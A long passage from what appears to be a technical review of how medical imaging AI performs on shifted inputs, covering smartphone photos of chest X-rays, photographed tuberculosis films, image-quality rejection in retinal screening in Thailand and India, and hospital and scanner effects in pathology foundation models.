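In *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021) trained a single network on about 248,000 X-rays from a Boston hospital. They tested it on other X-rays from the same hospital and on X-rays from Stanford, the source of the CheXpert images. Three people photographed both test sets using eight phones and eight monitors. Nine medical residents then photographed the Stanford set again with their own phones and monitors, as if sending the pictures to a radiologist. Together with photos from a further test of ten device combinations, these totalled 6,453. The scanning app Microsoft Office Lens automatically straightened each photo.

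The average AUROCs cover the five findings above and pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

| | Original images | Phone photos | Camera effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, the training hospital | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 |
| Stanford, another hospital | 0.75 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Hospital effect | −0.11 | −0.10 | |

The X-rays stay the same across each row while the camera changes, and the hospital changes down each column. A developer who tested the network only on Boston originals would have expected 0.86 but got 0.67 on Stanford photos. The change of hospital accounts for 0.11 of that 0.19 drop, and the camera for 0.08. Averaging the study's own results for each finding gives slightly different figures, with the two effects almost equal at about 0.09 each.

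The hospital effect may reflect differences in labeling as well as differences between patients. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and radiologists at the two hospitals may use a word like "consolidation" differently. The network's AUROC for atelectasis fell from 0.81 on Boston originals to 0.63 on Stanford originals, but only from 0.91 to 0.89 for pleural effusion.

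Averaged over all findings, the camera effect is nearly the same across hospitals, but it differs for individual findings. Photos lowered the AUROC for atelectasis by 0.17 in Boston and by 0.02 at Stanford, where it was already poor. For pleural effusion, the loss was 0.04 in Boston and 0.11 at Stanford. A clinic interested in one disease therefore couldn't predict its result by adding the two average effects.

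### Retraining on simulated photos

Kuo and colleagues' remedy, which they call "recalibration", is to retrain the network on X-rays that software has altered to resemble phone photos. The word normally means adjusting a model's probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.7 have the disease.

The software adds eight kinds of damage, including moiré, overexposure, motion blur, colour changes and compression, roughly in the order they would arise between the monitor and the saved file. Ten settings control how strong or frequent the damage is. The team chose their values by trying many combinations and comparing the altered X-rays with 175 real photos, using one measure of structural similarity and another of the distribution of brightness. They then trained a new network on two altered versions of every Boston X-ray. The original network had also been trained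 on two versions of each, but with only small rotations and changes of shape, so both networks had the same number of training images.

The retrained network scored 0.84 on Boston photos, up from 0.77, and 0.75 on Stanford photos, up from 0.67. Retraining recovered most of the performance lost to photographing the X-rays, but the gap between hospitals remained. The network also scored 0.75 on the residents' photos. These are a better test because the 175 photos used for tuning came from the same pool of phones and monitors as the team's other photos.

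The team also trained on real photos. Fine-tuning the original network on 1,759 Boston photos gave 0.71 on the Stanford photos, and training a new network on the Boston photos alone gave 0.59. The second result is weak evidence about the value of real photos, because 1,759 images are very few for training a network from scratch. The retrained network had almost half a million. Training on equal numbers of real and simulated photos would show whether simulated photos are better.

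ECG digitizers gained far less from simulated damage. This may be because Kuo and colleagues matched their simulation to real photos, while most ECG teams relied on a drawing program's settings. Another possible reason is that the scanning app had already corrected much of the geometric distortion, which simulated noise can't fix.

In the ten-device test, one physician photographed the same 202 X-rays ten times, nine times with different combinations of phone and monitor and once under brighter light. The original network averaged an AUROC of 0.74 and the retrained one 0.80. The team measured how consistent each network's outputs were across devices using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the outputs for each X-ray agree perfectly and close to 0 when they vary as much between photos of one X-ray as between different X-rays. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.39 to 0.77 for the original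 network and 0.85 to 0.93 for the retrained one. The text calls the original network's value "significantly higher", but this must be a slip for "lower", because it contradicts both these figures and the team's conclusion that the retrained network was more consistent.

### Why the drops differ

Kuo and colleagues suggest that the Stanford group saw a small drop because it used few photos and only five findings. They say their own network's drop was similarly small on those five findings at the training hospital. Their published results don't support this, because even with pneumothorax excluded, the network's average on Boston images falls from 0.86 to 0.76.

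Labels are also an unlikely cause. Rajpurkar and colleagues used the majority view of five radiologists as the correct label, which should be more accurate than diagnoses extracted from reports. But random labelling errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5, on originals and photos alike, so they would make the drop in Kuo and colleagues' study look smaller, not larger.

Careless photography can't explain the drop in scores either. The residents had the least instruction, but the original network scored highest on their photos, at 0.70, compared with 0.67 on the team's photos of the same Stanford X-rays. The residents also used different phones and monitors, which may have raised the score.

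The models are a more likely explanation. Competition ensembles combine many networks, so a photo that misleads one of them may not mislead the rest. Chong, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested a single network in *Image Projective Transformation Rectification with Synthetic Data for Smartphone-captured Chest X-ray Photos*. It averaged 0.887 on the original CheXpert test images and 0.710 on monitor photos of the same 668 X-rays. This is a drop of 0.177, compared with a drop of 0.008 in the competition models' simple mean on the same five findings.

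The X-rays and diagnoses were the same in both tests, but the photos may not have been. Chong and colleagues used the hidden test set of a public photo collection described in *CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020). A physician took those photos with an iPhone 8, changing the angle and distance between pictures. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite the same collection as their source, but they report instructions to hold the phone steady and take five seconds. Those instructions match the ones in *CheXpedition*, whose photographer used an iPhone 7. If there were two sets of photos, the steadier one would have been easier to read. The choice of photos affects the size of the drop, because the same single network lost only 0.07 on a smaller set of monitor photos taken with a OnePlus 6.

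### Straightening the X-ray before reading it

Chong and colleagues also tested what part of the damage came from the position of the camera. When someone photographs a flat image from an angle, each point (x, y) of the original moves to

x′ = (θ₁x + θ₂y + θ₃) / (θ₇x + θ₈y + 1)

y′ = (θ₄x + θ₅y + θ₆) / (θ₇x + θ₈y + 1)

so eight numbers describe the whole distortion, including the shift and change of size when the X-ray fills only part of the frame. The team trained a network to estimate these numbers from a photo. Its training images were X-rays that software had shrunk, turned and tilted, then pasted onto everyday photographs, sometimes with a dark border to imitate the monitor. A program then reverses the distortion and passes the result to the disease classifier, which stays as it was.

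With this step added, the single network's score on the 668 monitor photos rose from 0.710 to 0.880, within 0.007 of its score on the originals. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from angle and framing. The moiré, glare and colour changes, which were still in the pictures, made little difference. On photos of X-ray film, the score rose from 0.599 to 0.802. It is unclear how much loss remained there, because the films showed other patients and the team had no digital originals for them.

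This seems to conflict with the results of Kuo and colleagues. Their app had straightened the photos, yet their network still lost about 0.09, and training on simulated noise recovered most of that loss. The conflict may arise because the app cropped some photos badly, or because the two classifiers were trained differently. Kuo and colleagues trained their original network without varying brightness or contrast, so it may have been unusually sensitive to changes in them. Chong and colleagues varied brightness, contrast and noise when training the classifiers for their competition entry, and may have done the same for this one. Running both classifiers on both sets of photos, with and without straightening, would show whether the photos or the training made the difference.

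### Large patterns and exact positions

Many findings on a chest X-ray are large, and doctors judge some of them by proportion. For example, a heart is usually considered enlarged if it takes up more than half the width of the chest. Shrinking the whole image by 20% doesn't change that proportion, but it would make an ECG digitizer with a fixed scale misplace most of the heartbeats. A large pleural effusion turns the lower part of a lung white, which is still visible through moderate blur or moiré. ECG classifiers, which also rely on patterns, performed better on photos than digitizers did in the 2024 Challenge. The metrics add to the difference, because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, while every misplaced peak lowers the SNR.

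The size of a finding only partly explains how much performance drops. A pneumothorax often appears as a thin line near the edge of the lung, which blur could easily hide. In the study by Kuo and colleagues, it had the largest drop of the six findings on Stanford photos, from 0.73 to 0.58, but atelectasis and consolidation dropped more on Boston photos. The single network tested by Chong and colleagues also lost performance on large patterns until they corrected the framing. A network trained on X-rays that fill the frame may not recognise even a large abnormality when the X-ray is small, tilted and surrounded by desk. Kuo and colleagues say that finding lung nodules in cancer screening requires high-resolution images, and they don't intend their method for that use.

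### Tuberculosis software and photographed film

Both 2021 studies tested research models, but more recent work has tested commercial tuberculosis software on photos of X-ray film, which many clinics still use. Film on a light box has no screen pixels, so these photos should have less moiré than photos of a monitor.

*Comparative Evaluation of Digital and Analog Chest Radiographs to Identify Tuberculosis* (Chattoraj, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) tested qXR, a product of the authors' employer, Qure.ai, on 10,000 digital X-rays that the team printed on film and photographed with three phones. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* (Ridhi, Robert and colleagues, 2024), whose authors included Qure.ai staff, tested qXR on 1,278 X-rays from a screening project in the Indian state of Bihar. *Bridging the analog divide* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues,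 2026) was the first independent test of Genki, a program from the Indian company DeepTek, on photographed film. It used X-rays of 1,466 adults in Ho Chi Minh City.

| Study | Software | AUROC, digital files | AUROC, photos of film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattoraj and colleagues | qXR | 0.941 | 0.893 to 0.917, depending on the phone |
| Ridhi and colleagues | qXR | 0.951 | 0.937 |
| Codlin and colleagues | Genki | 0.94 | 0.92 |

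Chattoraj and colleagues give 0.928 for the digital files in their abstract but 0.941 in their results. Only 0.941 is consistent with the differences the abstract reports for the three phones. Ridhi and colleagues had no laboratory tests for tuberculosis, so their figures measure agreement with radiologists.

These drops, of 0.01 to 0.05, are closer to those in *CheXternal* than to those found by Kuo and colleagues, but they can still matter a great deal in a clinic. Codlin and colleagues set Genki's threshold separately for each kind of image so that it would find 53 of the 58 people with tuberculosis. At those thresholds, it correctly cleared 89.3% of the people without the disease using digital files and 81.1% using photos. The photos therefore produced about 266 false alarms, compared with 151 for the files, which would send 115 more people for a sputum test. The difference in AUROC was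 only 0.02 and not statistically significant, partly because so few people in the study had tuberculosis.

The threshold may need to change with the camera. Chattoraj and colleagues found that the best threshold for qXR was 0.51 on digital files and between 0.59 and 0.64 on photos, depending on the phone. Higher scores on photos would fit this result better than their explanation that digital files scored higher, which would call for a lower threshold on photos. Codlin and colleagues did find higher scores on photos with Genki, whose median score for people without tuberculosis rose from 0.01 to 0.03. A clinic that kept its old threshold could therefore flag more healthy people, even if the software ranked patients almost as well as before.

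Averages can also hide changes in individual results. At qXR's standard threshold, Ridhi and colleagues found that 57 X-rays changed from positive to negative when the software read the photo instead of the file, and 64 changed from negative to positive. The number of positives rose by only seven, but 121 of the 1,278 patients (9.5%) got a different result. The two radiologists who read every pair were also inconsistent. One gave different answers for the file and the photo in 24% of cases, and the other did so in 7%.

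Software that loses accuracy on photos may still do better than the people available to read the film. Ten tuberculosis clinicians in Ho Chi Minh City, reading the digital files, found 79.0% of cases on average and correctly cleared 84.8% of the people without the disease. Genki, reading photos with its threshold set to find the same share of cases, correctly cleared 92.1%. Medical Dialogues' *AI Matches Radiologists in Detecting TB From Photographed Chest X-Rays* reports another study comparing qXR with experienced radiologists on photographed film. Matching a radiologist is useful to a clinic that has none, but it doesn't show that the software reads photos as well as digital files.

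All three teams photographed the films under good conditions. Chattoraj and colleagues fixed the phone and light box in place, Ridhi and colleagues had staff hold the phone parallel to the film in a dark room, and Codlin and colleagues used a tripod in a dark room. The films were also fresh prints of digital X-rays, not conventional film from older machines. Codlin and colleagues say it is still unclear how room lighting, a tilted phone or a lower-resolution picture would affect Genki. They suggest that developers have the software check the quality of each photo and prompt the user to retake poor ones.

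Clinics may soon face these conditions more often. In July 2026 the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) announced agreements that make Genki and a competing program, CAD4TB, available to public and non-profit buyers in 138 low- and middle-income countries. The WHO recommends that such software may replace human readers for digital chest X-rays, but its recommendation doesn't mention photos of film. A clinic that plans to photograph its films would need to set the threshold using its own phone, light box and room, since the published thresholds come from other equipment.

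## Eye screening in Thai clinics, where the model refused images

The ECG digitizers and X-ray models described so far were scored on every picture they received, so bad photos lowered their scores. Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels in the retina, has a quality gate that rejects poor photos before diagnosis. When Google tried the program in Thai clinics, it stayed accurate on the photos it accepted, but it rejected more than a fifth of the photos that nurses took.

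### Accuracy on archived photos

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Its health ministry wants to screen at least 60% of diabetic patients, but the national programme, which began in 2013, was reaching fewer than half each year. To find out whether software could help, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues ran Google's model on photos from the programme's archives (*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, 2019). The photos came from 7,517 patients in all 13 health regions, and clinics had taken them with cameras from six manufacturers. Google had developed the model on American and Indian photos, so this was an external validation on the kinds of camera that Thai clinics have.

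For retinopathy of at least moderate severity, the model's sensitivity (recall), the share of diseased cases it finds, was 97%. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears, was 96%. The programme's own graders, who were eye doctors, nurses and technicians, had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 98%.

These figures were probably too high even for archived photos. When the model and the grader agreed on a photo, the team usually treated their grade as correct. A panel of specialists checked a sample of these cases and sometimes disagreed with both. After the team extrapolated from that sample, the model's estimated sensitivity fell to 86% and the graders' to 61%.

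Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues also excluded 4,595 of 29,943 photos (15%) because the model, the grader or both had marked them as ungradable, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. They had assumed that 20% would be ungradable when they calculated how many patients to include. A study can make up for excluded photos by enrolling extra patients, but a clinic patient whose photo is unusable can be left without a result.

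### Eleven clinics and a slow internet connection

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines how nurses used the program at 11 clinics. The researchers visited regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview staff (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

Nurses took the photos, as they had before the program arrived. Back then, they emailed normal-looking photos to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks and usually got the results one or two weeks later. Most nurses felt they could recognise retinopathy but not judge its severity. One told the team, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." The program could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

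A retinal camera photographs the back of the eye through the pupil. The pupil narrows in a bright room and lets in less light, so parts of the photo may come out dark. Beede writes that lighting varied between clinics and that some photos had blurs or dark areas, which could hide the features needed for a diagnosis. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the program rejected more than a fifth of the images.

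In the archive study, the model had rejected at most 15%. One possible reason for the difference is that this study included only patients with photos on file from both 2015 and 2017, which would have excluded anyone whose eyes a clinic had given up trying to photograph.

Staff told patients with rejected photos to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photo showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photos to get them accepted. The program also had to upload each photo to a remote server. At one clinic with a slow connection, a nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and staff had screened only ten in the first two hours. Testing the model on archived photos, even well-chosen ones, could not have revealed this delay.

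During the study, the researchers stopped automatically referring every patient with an ungradable photo. Instead, they had eye specialists review the photo alongside the patient's medical records and decide whether the patient needed to travel.

### The arithmetic of refusal

The sensitivity of a screening programme depends on what happens to the patients whose photos the gate refuses:

programme sensitivity = (1 − r) · s + r · a

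Here r is the share of people with the disease whose photos the gate refuses, s is the model's sensitivity on accepted photos, and a is the share of refused people with the disease who still get a proper eye examination. The formula assumes that this examination always finds the disease.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have retinopathy that needs treatment. The gate rejects images from 20% of patients, at the same rate for those with and without the disease. For the remaining patients, the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

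| | All refused patients examined | All refused patients lost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get an answer from the model | 800 | 800 |
| Diseased patients the model finds | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Refused patients with the disease who see a specialist | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Programme sensitivity | 92% | 72% |
| Patients sent to a specialist | 308 | 108 |

The model's sensitivity on accepted photos is 90% in both columns, so a study that excluded refused photos would report the same figure for both programmes. If half of the patients whose photos were refused saw a specialist, programme sensitivity would be 82%. Sending all of these patients to a specialist finds the most disease but almost triples referrals, and 180 of the 200 additional patients do not have the disease.

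The example assumes that disease is equally common among refused and accepted patients, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (2018) used the records of 799 people in an American screening programme who had an ungradable photo and then a full eye examination within a year. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012) reported on 3,567 people whose first photos were ungradable. At their next screening, 10% had retinopathy and 62% did not. The other 28% had ungradable photos again, so their condition remained unknown.

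A German study found more disease among patients without a result than among those with one. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested IDx-DR, a competing program, on 1,716 patients at a diabetes centre. Staff took the photos without pupil-widening drops, and an ophthalmologist later used drops to examine every patient. IDx-DR gave no result for 25.5% of patients because of image quality, and another 7.8% lacked the photos it required.

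On the remaining patients, its sensitivity for retinopathy beyond the mild stage was 90.2%, almost the same as in the worked example. Over all patients, including those without a result, it was 52.7%. The study's figures imply that of the 313 patients with such disease, 130 (42%) had no result, compared with 31% of the other patients. A clinic that knew only that 33% of all patients had no result would therefore have underestimated the share of diseased patients the program left out.

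If the clinic had referred everyone without a result, 295 of the 313 (94%) would have reached an ophthalmologist, and 48% of all patients would still have been spared an examination. The photos and the model are the same in both cases, so the difference between 53% and 94% depends entirely on what the clinic does after a refusal.

### What followed in Thailand

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported the main accuracy results from the Thai clinics two years after the field study. Its analysis covered 7,651 people screened by the program at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. Given those dates, this is probably the trial that Beede and colleagues were working alongside. If so, its results were collected under much the same conditions and don't cover how the program performed after later repairs.

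The model found 91.4% of patients with vision-threatening disease and correctly cleared 95.4% of the others. The regional retina specialists who checked its work found 84.8% and correctly cleared 95.5%. On the archived photos, the model had scored 93.6% and 98.2% for the same group of conditions, though those figures are per photo rather than per patient. Accuracy fell only slightly between the archive and the clinic, far less than the ECG digitizers' scores fell between scans and phone photos. The gate probably helped by removing many of the photos that differed most from the development images.

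The program's workflow sent 31.5% of patients to a specialist, including those with ungradable photos or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. As a safety measure, a retina specialist also read every photo. This protected patients from the program's mistakes, but a service that needs a specialist for every photo doesn't relieve the shortage of specialists.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on the trial, two ophthalmologists similarly pointed out that Thailand's usual graders are not retina specialists, so a routine service that relied on them for second readings might be less accurate. Yuan and Lee called several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven", including better referral attendance among patients who get an immediate result. They also noted that nobody had validated solutions to the slow connections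 and camera problems.

Later work in Thailand tried to improve attendance, the *a* in the formula. In January 2022, Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok began a trial with Google and a Thai research institute that combined the screening program with a system for tracking referrals. *Implementation of an Integrated System of Artificial Intelligence and Referral Tracking* (Ruamviboonsuk, Thongthong and colleagues, 2023) reports on the project. There is now some evidence for the benefit that Yuan and Lee questioned. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up as those in the comparison group.

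In November 2026, Thailand's health ministry and the drug company Bayer announced a push for AI retinal screening with a target of four million people, according to a press release carried by the Thai news site Sanook. At a refusal rate of 20%, screening all four million once would leave 800,000 people needing another photo, a specialist's reading or an examination.

### The same program in India

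Google's program, now called ARDA, has screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 4,537 photos, one per patient, drawn at random from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. On gradable photos, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages. It graded the four cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral.

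The program rejected 20.9% of the photos, about the same share as in Thailand, but ophthalmologists judged only 13.1% ungradable. At least 351 of the program's 947 rejections (37%) were therefore photos that the ophthalmologists could read, even if it rejected every photo they judged ungradable. The Thai nurses who thought the program was rejecting usable photos may often have been right.

The Indian sites had a fuller procedure for handling rejections. Staff took up to three photos of each eye without drops. If all three were ungradable, they widened the pupil with drops and tried again. They referred the patient if the program still marked either eye as ungradable. The sample contained single photos, so the share of patients left without a result after all these attempts may have been well below 20.9%.

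The program rejected 32.5% of photos from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest this is because older patients more often have cloudy eyes or pupils that don't widen fully. A clinic with many elderly patients can therefore expect more refusals than average, even with a good camera and a dark room.

Most of the fixes in both countries changed what staff did before and after the model refused a photo. Having a specialist read the rejected photos, as the Thai researchers did, can save many patients a journey. If specialists could read 37% of them, as in India, 74 of the 200 patients whose photos were refused in the worked example would get a result from the photo they already had, and the other 126 might need to travel.

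### Was the program right to refuse?

Arguably, the model was right to refuse these images, and the fault lay with the clinics' rooms, cameras and routines. If a shadow covers part of the retina, nobody can tell from the photo whether that part is healthy. In the archive study, specialists reviewed about 1,000 photos on which the model and the Thai grader disagreed about quality, and sided with the model 71% of the time.

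A program that rarely refuses images can be dangerous. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a different program, used at a health centre in Punjab, India, that accepted 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders could not grade 50 of the eyes, and the program flagged only 8% of those. Twenty-one of the 50 had cataracts, a clouding of the lens that can itself cause blindness. Those patients could have gone home with a result of "no retinopathy", when a refusal would have given them a reason to see an eye doctor.

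Better photography also reduces refusals. Poschkamp and colleagues attribute most of their refusals to undilated pupils, and cite a study in which human graders rejected only 2.5% of images taken after staff had dilated the pupils with drops. But drops take time to work and blur the patient's vision for hours, so a busy clinic has reasons to avoid them.

The clinics are only partly responsible for the refusals, because the developer decides how strict the image-quality check is. The German team ran a second program, RetCAD, on the same patients. It flagged poor photos from 7% of them, while IDx-DR refused 25.5%, and it still scored the flagged photos for severity. At the manufacturer's threshold, it detected only 70% of the patients with more than mild disease. After the team lowered the threshold, it would have missed two severe cases, the same number as IDx-DR, and sent 766 patients to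 an ophthalmologist instead of 900. The team chose that threshold using the same patients, so the result would probably be somewhat worse on new ones.

Whether refusing photos finds more disease depends on how many of the refused patients are then examined. Suppose the model would detect 60% of the disease in the photos it now refuses. Refusing them finds more disease only if more than 60% of the affected patients go on to have an examination. They probably would in a city hospital with its own eye clinic. In a rural clinic whose patients must travel to another town, accepting more photos might find more disease, although it would also give more people false reassurance or false alarms. Programs that check ECG photos before reading them involve the same choice.

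Brant and colleagues say that ARDA's gate is set to favour accurate diagnosis over accepting more photos, and that each institution could in principle have its own setting. To choose that setting well, a clinic needs to know the model's accuracy on accepted photos, but also how many of its patients have their photos refused, how many of those patients have the disease, and how many turn up for the examination.

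## Large pretrained models given unfamiliar images

Most of the models described so far learned one task from one kind of image. A newer approach pretrains a large network on a large, varied set of images, usually without diagnoses, then adapts it to many tasks. Developers often call such a network a foundation model. It converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar images should get similar embeddings. Developers can leave the network unchanged (frozen) and train only a small classifier, called the readout, to turn embeddings into diagnoses.

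Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that pretraining has only partly closed the shift gap. If the pretraining images covered enough devices, angles and lighting, the model might give a scan and a photo of the same thing nearly the same embedding, which would close the gap.

### Several photos of one skin condition

Patients who consult a dermatologist remotely often send several photos. In *Picking the Right Image to Classify*, Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues (2026) used sets of photos like these to test nine frozen networks, two pretrained on medical skin images and seven on general images. Of the six public datasets they used, two contain pictures of different parts of the same patient's body, two show each lesion from different viewpoints or through different instruments, and two contain repeated pictures of the same lesion.

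On average, two photos of the same case received different predictions 50% of the time, and their embeddings were 0.62 times as far apart as those of different cases. When the photos show different parts of the body, some of that distance comes from differences in the skin rather than the camera.

The team then asked how much a clinic could gain by choosing the right photo. They scored the predictions with weighted F1, an average of the F-measure across diagnoses that gives common diagnoses more weight. The table gives the gain over picking a photo at random, averaged over the six datasets.

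| Way of using a case's photos | Gain in weighted F1 (points) |
|---|---|
| Pick the photo whose embedding has the most typical length | 0.3 |
| Pick the photo most similar to the case's other photos | 0.8 |
| Take the most common prediction | 1.6 |
| Pick the photo most typical of its predicted diagnosis | 2.4 |
| Pick the photo whose prediction is most stable under small changes | 2.5 |
| Pick the photo with the highest confidence | 3.7 |
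| Combine confidence and typicality | 4.4 |
| Average the predicted probabilities of all photos | 4.4 |
| Pick a correctly classified photo whenever there is one | 19.6 |

The last row is an upper limit and not a usable method, because it requires knowing the diagnosis. Its score is partly luck, since a model gets one guess per photo and so several per case. With four possible diagnoses and three photos per case, random guessing would be right on 25% of photos, but at least one of the three guesses would be right in 58% of cases.

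The best selector recovered 22% of the possible gain on average. Gröger and colleagues put its limit at about a quarter, but their own table shows it recovering 41% (7.7 of 19.0 points) on a dataset that pairs an ordinary photo with one taken through a dermatoscope (a lit magnifier). There, it may have detected which of the two kinds of picture its readout was trained on. Averaging the predictions from several photos did as well as the best selector and is simpler for a clinic that already has those photos.

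### Why outlier checks and confidence miss these errors

An outlier detector flags images whose embeddings are unlike those of the development images. It might catch an X-ray sent to a skin model by mistake, but it can miss an error caused by photographing a rash from an unusual angle. The angle can move the photo's embedding across the readout's boundary between two diagnoses while leaving it among the embeddings of other skin photos.

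The results fit this account, because embedding length, a simple outlier score, separated correctly classified photos from misclassified ones no better than chance. The quality gate in Google's eye-screening program would not help either, because a photo can be sharp and well lit but taken from an unfamiliar angle.

Confidence is the highest probability that the readout gives to any diagnosis. Among cases with both right and wrong predictions, its AUROC for identifying the right ones was 0.58 to 0.70, depending on the dataset. Even at 0.70, if each correctly classified photo were paired with a misclassified one, the misclassified photo would have the higher confidence in three out of ten pairs. Confidence is a weak guide partly because the readout computes it from the same displaced embedding as the diagnosis. If the angle moves the embedding well past the boundary, the readout gives the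 wrong diagnosis a high probability.

A weak signal adds little accuracy, as this formula shows:

accuracy = A + M · h

A is the share of cases in which every photo gets the right prediction, M is the share with both right and wrong predictions, and h is how often the selector picks a right prediction in the mixed cases. Suppose A and M are both 40%. Picking at random with h = 50% gives an accuracy of 60%. Raising h to 60% gives 64%, and perfect selection gives 80%. In the six datasets, M ranged from 31% to 49%.

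These results don't fully test whether varied training solves the problem. Although the pretraining was varied, Gröger and colleagues trained each readout on only one type of photo, such as close-ups, and then applied it to every type. A readout trained on all the types might give more consistent answers. Still, the possible gain from choosing the right photo was much the same for all nine networks, with a standard deviation below 2 points, so pretraining on skin images did not noticeably reduce it.

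### Hospital and tissue on microscope slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue on glass slides. A scanner digitizes each slide, and software cuts the image into small tiles. The colours depend on the laboratory's stain and the scanner, so each tile contains information about the hospital as well as the tissue.

De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that embeddings from pathology models predicted an image's hospital more accurately than its tissue source or cancer type. When a classifier built on these embeddings named the wrong cancer, it was often because the image resembled images of other cancers from the same hospital. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, tested 20 models on data from 34 medical centres and found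 that all of them had this weakness to some degree.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured which influence is stronger, tile by tile. For each tile they found the five nearest tiles with the same tissue type from another hospital, at an average distance d₁, and the five nearest with a different tissue type from the same hospital, at an average distance d₂. They then computed

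margin = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

A positive margin means that tissue matters more than hospital for that tile, and a negative one means the reverse.

On 20,400 tiles of tumour and normal tissue, the median margin was positive for 13 of 20 pathology models and negative for the other seven. The highest median was 0.20, so the typical tile was 1.5 times as far from different tissue from the same hospital as from the same tissue from another hospital. The lowest was −0.44, so the typical tile was 2.6 times as far from the same tissue from another hospital as from different tissue from the same hospital. Tissue mattered more than hospital for the typical tile in 19 of the 20 models on a second collection and in all 20 on a third.

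So by 2026 these models no longer generally encoded the hospital more strongly than the tissue, at least for broad differences such as tumour versus normal. But the hospital could still be predicted from every model's embeddings, with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. The share of tiles for which the hospital mattered more than the tissue ranged from 9% in the best model to 99% in the worst.

Grisi and colleagues explain that pretraining without labels can itself teach a network to recognise a laboratory's stain, because it rewards the network for capturing any recurring pattern, and a stain recurs as reliably as a type of cell. They also tested a network pretrained on everyday photographs. Its median margin of 0.05 was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models, but it was worse than all 20 at recognising tumours. Specialised pretraining may therefore have made both the tissue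 and the hospital easier to recognise.

The traces do most harm when hospital and diagnosis are correlated, for example when one hospital supplies most of the tumour images. A classifier can then use the hospital's stain as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data in which the hospital predicted the tissue increasingly well. Models with lower margins lost more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 between margin and resistance to the shortcut. The correlations were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, on hospitals absent from training.

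### The same 384 slides on five scanners

Hospitals differ in their patients and stains as well as their scanners. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the scanner's effect by digitizing the same 384 breast tumour slides on each of five scanners from three manufacturers. The slides came from a hospital in Stockholm, one per patient. Two of the scanners were the same model, which provided a check on the method.

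The team compared 13 pathology models and one older network pretrained on everyday photographs, keeping all of them frozen. They trained classifiers on American breast cancer slides from 825 patients and applied them to all 1,920 Stockholm images. The classifiers predicted the tumour's grade, in two versions of the task, and whether it tested positive for three receptors that guide treatment (ER, PR and HER2). They trained each classifier ten times on different random splits of the data.

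The first test was whether a slide's embedding stayed recognisable when the slide was scanned on another scanner. The nearest match among the other scanner's embeddings should be the same slide. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, the model CONCHv1.5 found the right slide 81.8% of the time and Phikon-v2 only 25.8%. Between the two identical scanners, every model was nearly perfect.

AUROC mostly stayed similar from scanner to scanner, although grading was consistently worse on one Grundium scanner for most models. The yes-or-no answers were less stable. To measure how often the five scans of a slide got the same answer, the team used Fleiss' kappa:

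κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa for agreement between scanners ranged from about 0.4, for Phikon-v2 on HER2, to 0.85, for CONCHv1.5 on ER. The low figure overstates the disagreement, because only 8.8% of the patients were HER2-positive. If a model calls that share positive, two scans would agree 84% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.4 means they agree about 90% of the time. The answer would still depend on the scanner for about one slide in ten.

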